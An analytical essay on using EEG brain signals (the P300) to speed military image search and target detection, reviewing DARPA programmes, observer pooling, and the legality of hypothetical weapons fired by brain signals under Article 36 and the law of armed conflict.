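These systems look for the P300, a change in the brain's electrical activity about 300 milliseconds or more after a person sees something they were looking for. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks it up through electrodes on the scalp. Suppose an analyst is searching footage of the farming valley for the rocket launcher:

1. Software cuts the footage into small pictures. It may first throw out those in which it finds nothing of interest.
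2. The analyst puts on an EEG cap and watches the pictures appear one after another in the same place on a screen, usually between 2 and 12 a second. At ten a second, the eyes have no time to move around a picture.
3. A launcher appears. If launchers are rare in the stream, recognising one produces a P300. In *EEGFaceSem* (2026), a recent set of recordings from people who only had to make a mental note of matching pictures, the response began about 250 milliseconds after the picture and lasted until about 600. At ten pictures a second, the stream has by then moved on by two to six pictures.
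4. The computer knows when each picture appeared, so it can cut out the second or so of EEG that followed each one. A classifier turns each piece into a score.
5. Software sorts the pictures by score, and someone takes an unhurried look at those at the top.

The classifier learns from a practice session in which the computer already knows which pictures contain targets. A US Army report by Ries, Gibson and colleagues (2014), *Progress Toward Adaptive Integration and Optimization of Automated and Neural Processing Systems*, uses a simple kind. It multiplies the voltage *r* at each electrode *n* and each moment *t* by a learned weight *w* and adds up the results:

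score = Σ *w*(*t*, *n*) × *r*(*t*, *n*)

The classifier labels a picture as a target if the picture scores above zero. Brain researchers normally average many responses to remove noise, but here the classifier has only one response to each picture, and a blink can obscure it.

The usual measure of such a classifier is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen target picture scores higher than a randomly chosen picture without a target. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Ries and colleagues asked people to look for soldiers with guns in scenes from a video game. The average AUC was 0.93 at two pictures a second and 0.875 at five. Scores were lower for the soldiers that viewers most often missed, such as distant or half-hidden ones. A well-camouflaged launcher would therefore tend to rank lower on the list, where the reviewer may never reach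 it.

### DARPA's work with image analysts

DARPA's Neurotechnology for Intelligence Analysts programme pursued this technique because satellites were producing more pictures than trained analysts could study. *Phase I Analysis Report for UCSD/SoCal NIA Team* (Makeig, 2007) describes a system that showed satellite pictures at 12 a second in bursts of about four seconds. It searched the EEG for "flickers of recognition" when an aircraft or a helipad appeared, then coloured a map by the estimated probability of a target at each spot. The analyst could zoom in on the coloured areas.

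Makeig used EEG because a button press comes too late to show which of several pictures the analyst meant, and because pressing might distract the analyst from the next ones. The aim was to classify pictures "without active intervention of the analyst". This is convenient in a search, but in an attack it would remove the only act that shows a person has made a decision.

The team tested 15 pilot subjects and three government analysts, and reported that EEG allowed accurate discrimination even at 12 pictures a second. Makeig was more cautious about EEG's role in an analyst's office. According to the report, the best eventual use may be some untested mix of monitoring, classification and feedback, and the search-path planning software could be useful in operations.

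Later research on soldiers' tasks gives a better estimate of the time saved. Ries and colleagues built a simulator in which a vehicle commander had to find an armed person at each crossroads, either by steering a camera or by watching pictures at five a second. After the pictures, the computer showed the three highest-scoring ones again for confirmation. Fourteen people took an average of 14 seconds with the pictures and 38 seconds with the camera. Accuracy was 85 percent with the pictures and 80 percent with the camera, a difference that could be due to chance.

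The confirmation step is the valuable part of this design because it gives the commander a second look. However, the commander saw only preselected pictures. In their comparisons, Ries and colleagues picked out the objects of interest, including the target, by hand to imitate a filtering program. A real program would miss some targets, and the commander would never see them.

### The threat-warning system of 2012

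DARPA's Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System was meant for soldiers watching open ground. It combined a 120-megapixel camera with a 120-degree view, software that picked out possible threats, and an EEG cap. The operator wearing the cap saw about ten of the resulting pictures a second. DARPA announced the test results in *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012). The camera and software alone gave 810 false alarms an hour. Adding the operator reduced this to five "out of a total of 2,304 target events per hour", and the system recognised 91 percent of targets. Adding a commercial radar raised detection to 100 percent.

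Cutting false alarms by more than 99 percent is impressive, but the release omits much of what a commander would need to know:

- It doesn't define a "target event". If all 2,304 were real targets, the testers staged one every 1.6 seconds. If they were everything that the software flagged or examined, the share of real threats is missing. The trade magazine article *DARPA surveillance system uses EEG for image filtering* (2012) read the figure as 810 false positives out of 2,304 events, which is a third version.
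- It doesn't give the software's detection rate without the operator, so nobody can tell how many real threats the operator's brain signals filtered out along with the false alarms.
- It gives no number of operators and no false-alarm rate with the radar switched on.
- It reports no test in which operators saw the same pictures and pressed a button.

The last omission matters because rapid presentation can help by itself. In behavioural experiments, Diaz, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*, found that people searched an image more accurately when it was shown in quick segments than when they viewed the full image for the same total time. Some of DARPA's gain may have come from having a person look, with or without a cap.

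The release also compares its results with those of existing tools, such as binoculars and portable radars, which it says miss at least 47 percent of threats. It doesn't say whether that figure comes from the same scenes.

### How many alerts are real

Even accurate figures from a test would not tell an operator how far to trust an alert, because that depends on how common threats are. As an illustration, suppose the 2,304 events an hour are nearly all harmless. The chance that a harmless event causes a false alarm is then about 5/2,304, or 0.22 percent. If *p* is the share of events that are threats, the share of alerts that are real is:

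0.91 × *p* / (0.91 × *p* + 0.0022 × (1 − *p*))

In 100,000 events, this gives the following results:

| Threats among the events | Threats detected | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 910 | 215 | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 | 217 | 30% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 217 | 4% |

The system is equally good in all three rows, but the same alert goes from probably right to almost certainly wrong only because the surroundings change.

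A second calculation does not depend on the undefined term "target event". If the system gives five false alarms an hour in the field, as it did in the tests, a soldier on a 12-hour watch would get 60. If one real threat appears during that watch, only about one alert in 67 will be genuine.

This is a good result for a system that tells someone where to look. Five alerts an hour leave up to 12 minutes to check each one, whereas 810 would leave less than five seconds. The same result would be disastrous for a weapon that fired directly on the signal, because nearly every shot on that watch would be at something harmless.

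Preferably, someone other than the person who wore the cap should take the second look. An operator who hears that their own brain responded to a truck may treat this as evidence about the truck, although the response only reflects their first glance. A colleague with the original footage is more likely to notice the pipes.

### Unusual threats

Brain-based search might seem ideal for airport security officers. *Through A Scanner Quickly*, by Trumbo, Matzen and colleagues, tested twelve of them with X-ray pictures of luggage. The officers saw the pictures in bursts of 50, each picture shown for a tenth of a second, and after each burst pressed a button to say whether there had been a threat. One kind of threat had a typical appearance, and the other varied a lot in appearance.

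| What the burst contained | Officers said "threat", bags seen from above | Officers said "threat", bags seen from the side |
|---|---|---|
| Typical-looking threat | 98% | 65% |
| Threat without a typical look | 39% | 32% |
| No threat | 25% | 28% |

The typical threats reliably produced a P300. The brain responses to the others were not measurably different from responses to the same bags with the threat removed. The officers' button presses were not much better, since the officers reported a threat almost as often when there was none. At this speed, the problem seems to be recognition itself, which a better EEG cap would not improve.

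The conditions favoured the officers, because the Transportation Security Administration had rated all the bags as easy and each threat lay entirely within one picture. However, none of the officers had practised this way of searching, and Trumbo and colleagues compared averaged signals without building a classifier for single pictures. Training might therefore improve the result. Until someone shows that it does, a force should assume that the technique finds launchers that are easy to recognise and would probably give a low score to one under a tarpaulin.

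Researchers also disagree about whether the EEG can reveal a target that the viewer never consciously noticed. Trumbo and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Dias and Parra that found no sign of this, and a study by Healy and Smeaton in which four EEG channels improved classification by nearly 50 percent over button presses alone. *Subliminal Salience Search Illustrated* argues that viewers consciously choose what to look for, but that their brains then compare most of the pictures with it unconsciously. The results of Ries and colleagues fit the sceptical view a little better, because people who missed more targets with the button also tended to give the classifier poorer signals.

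What the viewer can be responsible for depends partly on whether the signal requires awareness. If it appears only when the viewer has noticed something, it works as a very quick report, and an investigator can later ask what the viewer saw. If it also appears without awareness, an alert may concern a picture that the viewer would honestly deny having seen.

### Civilians who resemble the target

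Most laboratory tests ask people to find a rare target among plain backgrounds. A classifier can do well on such a test by detecting that something rare has appeared. Marathe, Ries and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance*, tested what happens when some non-targets are also rare. Seventeen people watched pictures of a simulated desert city at two a second and looked for a person carrying a weapon. In one condition all the other pictures were empty scenes, while in the other some showed an unarmed person.

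Adding unarmed people more than doubled viewers' error rate for the armed ones and raised their typical reaction time from 515 to 603 milliseconds. The brain's response to an unarmed person was, on average, between its responses to an armed person and to an empty street, and the classifier made many more mistakes. The pace was slow, and the weapon was never hidden behind a building or a tree.

This is the most worrying result about the P300 for the farmer. A flatbed with pipes is rare in the footage and looks something like a launcher, so it may well produce the response that the classifier detects. DARPA didn't state in its announcement whether its tests included unarmed people. If the false alarms the operator removed were mostly empty ground and swaying branches, the drop from 810 to five is weak evidence that the method can distinguish a farmer from a fighter.

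Marathe and colleagues tested a remedy in which the classifier kept the cases that scored far from the dividing line and returned the rest to the human for a slower look. Performance improved, but they had assumed that the human would then be right every time. The method also can't catch a flatbed that gets a high score, because only cases that score near the line go back to the human.

Another approach is to give civilians their own category. Ries and colleagues pointed out that real scenes contain background, insurgents and "noncombatant civilians", and showed that a classifier can separate three kinds of brain response. But the responses were to a moving person, a moving object and a person standing still, which are much easier to tell apart than armed and unarmed people.

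An analyst may also miss civilians who appear just after a target. *Illuminating consciousness* explains that people often miss a second target that comes 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, an effect called the attentional blink. At ten pictures a second, this covers the second to fifth pictures after the launcher. If the fourth shows a school bus pulling up, the analyst may not register it, even if told to look for both. Marathe and colleagues avoided the problem by always putting at least two background pictures after any picture of a person. Real footage isn't ordered this way, so software would have to add gaps or show the pictures around every detection again.

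### Pooling several observers

Recording several people looking at the same thing can give a clearer signal. The review *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* describes three main designs for these collaborative interfaces. The computer can average everyone's raw EEG into one signal. It can extract features from each person's EEG and give them all to one classifier. Or it can train a classifier for each person and combine the scores, which often works best because brains differ in the timing and strength of their responses.

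At the University of Essex, Matran-Fernandez and Poli (2017), in *Towards the automated localisation of targets in rapid image-sifting*, recorded eleven volunteers watching aerial pictures of London, some with an aeroplane added. The task for the computer was to work out whether the plane was on the left or the right. For this it used the N2pc, a weaker response than the P300 that shows which way attention has shifted. The researchers then combined the recordings into groups. With six pictures a second and an average of the individual scores, the median results were:

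| Observers in the group | AUC | Gain over the group's best member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | – |
| 2 | 0.85 | none |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

A group does much better than its typical member, but a force that can identify its best observer gets much of the benefit from that one person. Groups did better when their members were about equally good. The computer also had an easier job than in a real search, because it only had to tell which side the plane was on in pictures known to contain one. The volunteers themselves reported 82 percent of the planes at five pictures a second and 66 percent at ten, though they did the fastest session last and may have been tired.

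Ries and colleagues tried a more promising arrangement, in which five people each saw the same scene from a different angle. The average AUC for one person was 0.887, and a weighted combination of all five reached 0.991. The exact figure means little because the study tested only one team. But shared mistakes, the weakness of crowd labelling, are less likely when people have different viewpoints. For example, pipes that look like launch tubes from the side may be easy to recognise as pipes from above.

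A later Essex design uses EEG for a different purpose. Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues consulted the British defence ministry on the two tasks in *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making* (2021). In the first, a figure appeared for a quarter of a second in a dark corridor. In the second, a figure walked towards an outpost at night. Participants pressed a mouse button to say whether the figure wore a helmet or a cap. Working alone, they were right on average 80 percent of the time in the first task and 86 percent in the second.

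The interface kept those answers unchanged but gave more weight to the ones it estimated were more likely to be correct, based on each person's EEG, reaction time and stated confidence. In simulated groups of two to eight, this method did better than a simple majority vote on both tasks. The improvement was largest for pairs, partly because a tied majority vote is decided by a coin toss.

Two points in the paper weigh against relying on brain signals alone. In earlier research, groups whose choices a computer decoded from EEG did much worse than equally large groups that voted by pressing keys, because the decoding was often wrong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also say that a system using reaction times without EEG would perform only slightly worse, so a military force could get most of the benefit from button presses and a timer.

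### Who has decided?

Suppose three observers look at the truck in the valley. Two press "farm truck" and one presses "launcher". The interface rates the first two as unsure and gives each of their answers a weight of 0.4, while the third observer's answer gets 0.9. The group's answer is therefore "launcher", by 0.9 to 0.8, although two of the three observers pressed "farm truck".

Each observer gave their own answer, and *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments* stresses that the Essex researchers' interface "did not make automated decisions" and only produced weights for the operators' decisions. But in the example those weights determined the result, and none of the three observers chose them.

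If the computer pools brain signals without any button presses, the observers may not give individual answers. Suppose each of three observers' signals indicates an 80 percent chance of a launcher, which is odds of 4 to 1. If launchers and farm trucks are equally common and the observers' mistakes are independent, the combined odds are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. The system reports a 98 percent chance, which passes a 95 percent threshold. The calculation is correct if its assumptions hold, but no observer was that sure, and all three might have asked for another look.

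Responsibility is hard to assign in either case. The observers did not know what the group would conclude, the engineers did not see the truck, and the commander saw only a percentage. The tracing condition described earlier requires at least one person who properly understood what the system was doing, and here each person understood only part of it.

The anytime system of Bhattacharyya and colleagues offers a group decision as soon as the fastest member has answered and updates it as others respond. A commander in a hurry could therefore act on one person's view that is labelled on the screen as the group's.

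A force could still use pooled signals responsibly if it treated them as advice to one named officer, who reviews the footage and decides. That officer should see each observer's answer as well as the total. The force also has good reason to weigh some answers more heavily than others, because a system built for accuracy treats missing a fighter and mistaking a civilian for one as equal errors, contrary to the legal presumption of civilian status. It could therefore let one observer's confident "farm truck" stop the attack until somebody has checked, however the others voted.

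### Brain signals and computer vision in 2026

In *What Should EEG Be Aligned To?* (2026), a decoder used EEG to identify which picture a person was viewing. Its accuracy was 94.77 percent when it had trained on that person's recordings and 30 percent for people it had not trained on. *SCORE* (2026) presents a method to narrow this gap by adapting to a new person's EEG without labelled examples. Identifying what someone is looking at is a different task from detecting that they consider it a target, but the gap suggests that a test result for one operator may not hold for another.

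Groups remain an active subject too. *A group brain-controlled method for UAVs using a hybrid paradigm* pools several people's signals to control drones.

The original argument for using observers' brain signals was that computers could not recognise objects reliably enough. *Adaptive Modality Balanced Online Knowledge Distillation for Brain-Eye-Computer based Dim Object Detection* (2024) offers some support for this argument where training pictures are scarce. It compared a human, a computer and a combination of the two at finding faint objects in aerial pictures. The F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false detections, was 72 percent for the human, 26 percent for the computer and 88 percent for the combination. The human took 1,026 seconds, the computer three and the combination 245.

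In *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a vision program handled most pictures, and only the uncertain ones went to a person wearing an EEG cap. Accuracy, averaged over pictures with and without a hidden object, was 4.56 percentage points higher than with existing methods. The eight participants saw one picture a second, which is slow enough to answer each by pressing a button, but they did not use buttons. The experiment therefore shows the value of asking a person about hard cases, but not whether EEG is the best way to get the person's answer.

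Both comparisons used vision programs that are now old, and the first gave its computer only a few examples to learn from. Ukraine's developers have millions of labelled frames, and the Swedish drone found and ranked military vehicles without using brain signals. The argument that a human glance is needed to find common targets has become weak. It is stronger for new or disguised weapons, but the baggage study suggests that people are poor at finding those in a glance of a tenth of a second.

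Bhattacharyya and colleagues give a different reason for keeping a person involved. They accept that computer vision might do better at their two tasks, but argue that for ethical reasons a machine must not make potentially fatal decisions fully autonomously. The P300 is the wrong signal to use for that purpose. It can show that something in a picture matched what the analyst was looking for, but not whether the analyst thinks the people beside the truck are at risk or the attack is worth their lives. An analyst needs far longer than 300 milliseconds to make those judgements.

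## A gun fired by a brain signal: a legal review

No armed force is publicly known to have a gun that fires on a brain signal. In *Merging man and machine*, Koecke (2025) gave two hypothetical versions the kind of legal review that Article 36 requires for new weapons. In the first, a soldier fires by imagining a button press. In the second, the gun fires on the soldier's automatic response to a picture, before the soldier is aware of seeing it. Koecke found the first lawful and the second unlawful. Since both involve a human in every shot, Koecke has to explain what the human in the second version lacks.

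### How far off the weapon is

Mantellassi and Madziwa write in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (2025) that military use of such devices is still in its very early stages, with much of the research confined to laboratories in a few countries. In August 2025, however, the editors of an ICRC blog wrote in their introduction to a post by the researcher Anna Gielas that countries such as the United States and China were already field-testing brain–computer interfaces. Both accounts could be right if the field tests involve steering a drone or detecting that a pilot is tired.

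Electrodes on the scalp pick up a weak signal because the skull is in the way. Implants pick up a better one but usually require surgery. In 2024 Neuralink implanted a device that lets people control digital systems by thought, and its competitor Synchron has a device that reaches the brain through a blood vessel. An army that wanted the better signal would have to persuade healthy soldiers to have an implant.

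Military interest is much older than these companies. White (2008), in *Brave New World*, recounts that by 2000 a monkey with electrodes in its brain could guide a robotic arm 950 kilometres away over the internet. In 2007 Duke University and DARPA received a patent on equipment for transmitting brain signals. Its listed uses include "weapons or weapon systems", though a patent can list uses that nobody has built. Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, reports that in 2018 DARPA asked for proposals for two-way interfaces that need no surgery.

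Accuracy is far below what a gun would need. In a 2017 experiment by Marathe and colleagues, cited by Koecke, people watching fast streams of pictures had to engage anyone carrying a gun and spare anyone without one. The median error rate was between 5 and 12 percent, depending on the set-up. If unarmed people were mistaken for armed ones at the same rate, a weapon that acted on these responses would shoot at 5 to 12 of every 100 unarmed people it encountered.

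The case for the second version also depends on Koecke's claim that the brain reacts to a target much faster than any computer could, which is now outdated. In the earlier comparison on faint objects, the computer was hundreds of times faster than the human, although much less accurate. A brain may still be better at recognising something unusual, but an army that only wanted a fast reaction would have little reason to use one.

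### Mode A and Mode B

In both of Koecke's versions, an operator with a neural implant remotely controls a ground vehicle that carries a machine gun and a 360-degree camera. Suppose the vehicle is driving up the farm road in the valley when a farmer walks out of a barn with a length of pipe on one shoulder.

In Mode A, which uses an active interface:

1. The operator sees the farmer and turns the camera for a better look.
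2. The operator decides whether this is a fighter with a rocket launcher.
3. To fire, the operator imagines pressing a button with the right hand.
4. The computer recognises the brain activity that goes with this and fires the gun.

In Mode B, which uses a reactive interface:

1. Software shows the operator pictures of the surroundings, two to five a second.
2. One of them shows the farmer.
3. The operator's brain responds as it would to a man with a launcher.
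4. The computer detects the response and fires the gun.
5. The operator becomes aware of having seen a man with something on his shoulder.

The operator in Mode B can disconnect at any time, but this only prevents later shots. If the operator takes one second to notice a wrongful shot and disconnect, the software will have shown another two to five pictures, and the gun may have fired at someone else.

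### The soldier as part of the weapon system

Article 36 applies to weapons and to means and methods of warfare, so Koecke first has to decide what is under review. Koecke argues that the soldier doesn't become a weapon, because a weapon is an instrument. Someone with a gun fused to one hand would still be a person using a gun. Unlike an object, an operator in either mode is free to stop.

The operator does become part of a weapon *system*, which the law professor Michael Schmitt defines broadly to include the personnel it needs to work. Koecke supports this by comparing the gun with a rifle, which an enemy could capture and fire straight away, whereas this gun can't be fired without the operator's brain. The operator is therefore both a combatant and a component, and reviewers have to examine the human and the machine together.

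The comparison is a weaker reason to include the operator than it seems, because a rifle with a fingerprint lock is also useless to a thief, and nobody would call its owner a component. A better reason is that in Mode B the operator's brain recognises the target. A review of only the gun, the camera and the computer would leave out the part most likely to mistake a pipe for a launcher.

*Cyborg Soldiers* (Lubell and Al-Khateeb, 2022) adds a reason that applies to interfaces that also send information to the brain. A weapon normally carries out someone's intention, but such an interface can change that intention. The paper concludes that a review may have to cover how reliable the interface's alerts are and how they affect the soldier's actions.

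### Distinction and proportionality

A machine gun with ordinary bullets can hit one person without hitting the next, so the gun itself passes the test of distinction. The question is whether the operator can use it to attack only lawful targets. To do so, the operator has to recognise uniforms and also distinguish irregular fighters, and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, from other civilians.

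Koecke sees no special difficulty in Mode A, because the operator can hesitate, look around and think, like any soldier with a rifle. The operator in Mode B can't consciously foresee or control whether the gun will fire at a given moment. Koecke cites the error rates of 5 to 12 percent as evidence that such quick responses can be wrong.

Koecke is more cautious about proportionality. The law requires common sense and good faith in weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and Koecke allows that a brain might conceivably do some of this weighing unconsciously. But the operator could not guide, predict or overrule the result.

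### Why a good test result would not be enough

An army could reply that it had tested the operator. In a simulator, the computer would record the operator's automatic responses to thousands of scenes, and the operator would later judge the same scenes consciously, without time pressure. If the two sets of answers nearly always matched, the army could argue that the operator's automatic responses were as good as considered decisions and that no further control was needed.

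Koecke rejects this, mainly because of the duty of precaution. Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and a test that ends before the fighting starts does not meet that requirement. In Mode B, letting the same soldier decide consciously is also always an obvious feasible precaution. Koecke argues that Mode B can at best equal Mode A in following the law.

The army might answer that the delay would be too dangerous. Koecke replies that a rule against Mode B would bind both sides, so neither would be at a disadvantage, and that a force that speeds up the fighting by choosing such weapons can't use that speed to justify them. The first reply is weaker, since an enemy may break the rule or use autonomous weapons that react just as quickly. But an army could also defend itself against autonomous weapons with automatic systems, so it still would not need a human brain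 as the trigger.

Under the argument from precautions, Mode B is unacceptable because the same person could do better by thinking. This objection doesn't apply to an autonomous gun, which has no human operator, and Koecke accepts that one might argue that such a gun could outperform humans. Oddly, then, if two guns shot equally well in tests, the one with a human operator could fail this part of the review while the autonomous one passed.

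### The missing veto

Koecke then applies three elements of Kwik's model of control to the operator's own brain.

- *Awareness.* Simulations can teach the operator which signals fire the gun, and in which situations and states of mind the first reaction tends to be wrong. Mode B can meet this requirement.
- *Weaponeering.* The operator can learn where the system is suitable and leave it switched off elsewhere. Mode B can meet this one too.
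- *Context control.* The operator can set limits during the mission, such as how many targets the gun may engage in a given time. But the operator must also be able to abort an attack, and Mode B makes that impossible. The signal that fires the gun is the earliest sign of the operator's response, and it comes before the operator knows about it.

Koecke concludes that Mode A is lawful but Mode B is unlawful from the start, because an operator without a veto can't ensure lawful results, so Mode B violates distinction and proportionality in its normal use.

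The word "veto" is slightly misleading here, because neither a soldier who has pulled a trigger nor the operator in Mode A can take the bullet back. Both have a moment before the shot in which they can decide against it, which Koecke describes well as "the ability to hesitate just one more instance". The lack of a veto also doesn't make a result unpredictable, since a response could be very regular and still be impossible to stop. The conclusion therefore rests more securely on the duty of precaution than on predictability.

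Koecke also concedes that precautions may belong to the law on particular attacks and not to the general review of a weapon. If so, a state could lawfully develop and buy Mode B, but its commanders would have to decide each time whether they could use it with enough care, and they rarely could.

### Does the law need words?

The law professor Gregor Noll (2014), in *Weaponising Neurotechnology*, objects to weapons like Mode B on more basic grounds. Noll separates cognition (detecting something) from *re-cognition* (comparing it with criteria such as "combatant" and "civilian"). A brain can detect something in about 200 milliseconds, but Noll argues that re-cognition takes conscious reasoning. Ideally, the soldier can later justify the result in words.

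The difficulty is clearest with proportionality. The rule covers harm that an attacker *expects*, so the attacker has to imagine something that has not happened yet. To decide whether that harm is *excessive*, the attacker has to compare lives with military advantage, although the two have no common measure. Noll doubts that anybody can do this unconsciously in a fraction of a second. *Weaponising neurotechnology*, the published version, makes the strongest claim, which is that applying the law presupposes cognition that is "embodied in one single human being and coupled to language". That would also rule out firing a weapon based on the pooled signals of several observers, since no single person would have perceived and judged the target.

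Koecke replies that soldiers under fire don't debate with themselves either. This is a good reply to the claim that a lawful decision needs an inner conversation at the time, since a sentry who shoots at a muzzle flash hardly thinks in words. But the sentry can usually say afterwards what the flash looked like and why it seemed to be an attack, and an investigator can check the answer. The operator in Mode B could truthfully say only that the gun had fired. Noll's demand is more reasonable if it requires a person to be able to give reasons for firing, rather than to put them into words before firing.

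Noll also considers a machine that might meet the objection. Experts on the law of armed conflict from every continent would judge simulated attacks while devices recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Programmers would turn the patterns into software, the experts would correct its mistakes, and the weapon would refer unusual cases to a commander. Noll doesn't recommend building this machine, but uses it to ask what would still be missing. One answer is that the experts judged other attacks. When the farmer comes out of the barn, the weapon calls a commander only if the software classifies the case as unusual, and it won't do that for a pipe that looks exactly like a launcher.

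### Adding a pause

Noll allows one way for such a weapon to comply with the law, which is for a human superior to review every target before the gun fires. This would use up the time the weapon was meant to save. The operator could do a similar check. If the operator's brain responded to the picture of the farmer, the computer would stop the stream, show the picture again and wait for the operator to review it.

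The operator's role in Mode B depends on what the gun does if the operator does nothing. If it fires after two seconds unless the operator objects, Mode B is another veto with a short deadline, like the four-second button on the drone. If it doesn't fire until the operator imagines the button press, Mode B is Mode A with a faster search.

The second design keeps more of the speed than Noll suggests. While the operator looks again, the vehicle could turn the gun and focus the camera on the barn door, leaving only the decision whether to fire. Pointing a loaded gun at a farmer is frightening and could provoke someone to shoot, but it is much easier to undo than firing.

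### How late a person can change their mind

When people choose when to move, EEG shows a slow build-up before the movement, called the readiness potential. In 2016, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people could still stop once the build-up had begun, and measured how long they had to change their minds.

In the task described in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, a green light came on, and after about two seconds participants could press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light came on as the signal to stop. In the first phase, the red light came on at random, and the researchers used the EEG recordings to train a program to predict, imperfectly, when each person was about to move. In the next phase, the program switched on the red light when it detected a readiness potential.

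People could still cancel the movement after the readiness potential had begun, as long as the red light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the foot would have moved. If it came on later, they could not help moving. Matsuhashi and Hallett had earlier put this "point of no return" at about 130 milliseconds, according to *Probing for Intentions*.

The result suggests a limit on how much time an interface can save without taking away the person's chance to reconsider. An interface that acts only on signals from the last 200 milliseconds before movement, when the person can no longer stop, saves at most those 200 milliseconds plus the time the finger takes to move. To save more, it has to act while the person might still change their mind. A school bus travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers less than two metres in 200 milliseconds, so the gain is small if the person keeps the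 chance to reconsider.

Even that part is hard to use, because the point of no return varies from one movement to the next and may be impossible to identify in a single case. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* concludes that no critical action should be triggered in this way, because the extra speed takes away people's chance to re-evaluate the situation.

The experiment does not reproduce either of Koecke's modes. It used the readiness potential, whereas Mode B would use the response to a picture. The participants stopped because of a red light, not because they had noticed a pipe, and they had no reason to prefer one moment to another. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites later experiments which suggest that the readiness potential may be absent when people make deliberate choices. If so, a gun that fired on it would respond to idle impulses and might miss deliberate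 decisions.

### When the computer misreads the operator

Koecke's approval of Mode A assumes that the gun fires when the operator imagines the button press and at no other time. Real decoders make mistakes, and a gun has to avoid them every second that it is switched on. Suppose the computer checks the operator's brain once a second. Even a very small chance of a false command adds up:

| Chance of a false command at each check | Average time between unintended shots |
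|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 116 days |

A decoder that was right 99.9 percent of the time would therefore be unusable. Engineers could require a second imagined press a few seconds after the first. This would reduce the chance of a false command from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million if the two errors were independent, but they may share a cause. Lubell and Al-Khateeb note that electrical activity from muscles interferes with EEG, so a clenched jaw could produce both false commands. An ordinary safety catch held down by hand would be a better second check because it would fail for different reasons than the decoder.

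Mode A is therefore lawful only with a decoder that nobody has yet shown to exist. Reviewers would need to know how often the decoder produces false commands when operators are tired and frightened in a moving vehicle. They would have to test each operator separately, because decoders trained on one person often work poorly for another.

Gielas considers a complete ban on military brain–computer interfaces disproportionate, since it could hold back treatments for patients. States could instead forbid particular uses, as they did in 1995 with lasers designed to blind. Gielas lists a ban on interfaces that directly control weapons as one option. Such a ban would rule out both Mode A and Mode B. Armies would lose little, because a soldier who can press a button gains little from imagining the press instead.

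### Hacking and capture

Someone other than the operator might also send the command. Mantellassi and Madziwa report that researchers have shown how attackers could feed false signals into a connected interface, which could cause unwanted movements or change the user's behaviour. Attackers could also steal recordings of a soldier's brain activity or take over a vehicle. If a false signal imitated the imagined button press well enough, the gun would fire and its log would record the command as the operator's.

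Afina argues that users must have an unconditional way to override the technology. This override has to be separate from the interface to protect against hacking. A switch that cuts the gun's power would still work if an attacker controlled the decoder, whereas an imagined "stop" would have to pass through the decoder.

Attacking an interface may also injure the person connected to it. Lubell and Al-Khateeb imagine a force that disables hundreds of enemy interfaces with an electromagnetic pulse or malicious code, causing brain damage in their users. This might break the rule against unnecessary suffering. The victims could also include medics or wounded soldiers, whom it is illegal to attack.

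Captured soldiers with implants face a related danger, because they can't put down an implant, as they would a weapon, to show that they have stopped fighting. Their captors may fear that they are still transmitting or are about to call in an attack. Lubell and Al-Khateeb propose that soldiers declare the implant, switch it off and give the captors some way to check that it is no longer sending data. They accept that providing this check will be the hardest step, because no army wants to explain its equipment to the enemy.

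### Faster supervision by brain link

A brain signal could help a person stop a gun as well as fire one. In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Enemark considers a fighter pilot who supervises up to five armed drones flying nearby. The drones' software may produce information faster than the pilot can take it in. A two-way interface could send it straight to the pilot's brain and carry the pilot's orders back. Anika Binnendijk and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, whom Enemark cites, think such links could become the only way for humans to stay effectively involved and keep pace with machines.

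Enemark grants that the link might save civilians. Brain signals are faster than body movements, so the pilot could stop an attack on a wrongly identified airliner slightly sooner. But Enemark thinks two dangers outweigh this benefit. An enemy that fears hidden implants may harm any pilot it captures, whether or not the pilot has one. The pilot may also stop experiencing the drones' software as something separate. A person who feels "at one" with it would no longer see anything to override.

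The first drawback applies only to implants, as Enemark says, and a pilot who wore a removable cap would avoid most of it. The second is a prediction for which Enemark offers no experiment, but it is serious because it concerns the *sense of agency*, the feeling of having brought about an action oneself. Lubell and Al-Khateeb raise the same worry by comparing an alert sent to the brain with a comrade shouting "enemy to your left". A soldier can recognise a comrade's voice and may know that this comrade panics easily. An alert that arrives like the soldier's own perception gives no such clue to its source, so the soldier may not think to doubt it. The soldier may then only be carrying out the software's commands, despite being formally in the loop.

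Lubell and Al-Khateeb call for research on whether users can tell the machine's information from their own thoughts. Researchers could test this by having volunteers use an interface while the computer secretly adds some commands or alerts, and asking them each time whether it came from them or the computer. If volunteers often claimed the computer's contributions as their own, the fear that users' thoughts will merge with the machine's information would be well founded. A high sense of agency would not prove that they were in control, because people can feel responsible for something they did not cause.

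The gain in speed is also modest. Enemark notes that a pilot flying near the drones avoids the few seconds of delay that satellite links add for operators on another continent. Replacing the pilot's finger with a brain signal would save only a fraction of a second more. Most of the time goes into identifying the aircraft as an airliner, and a faster way to give the order doesn't shorten that.

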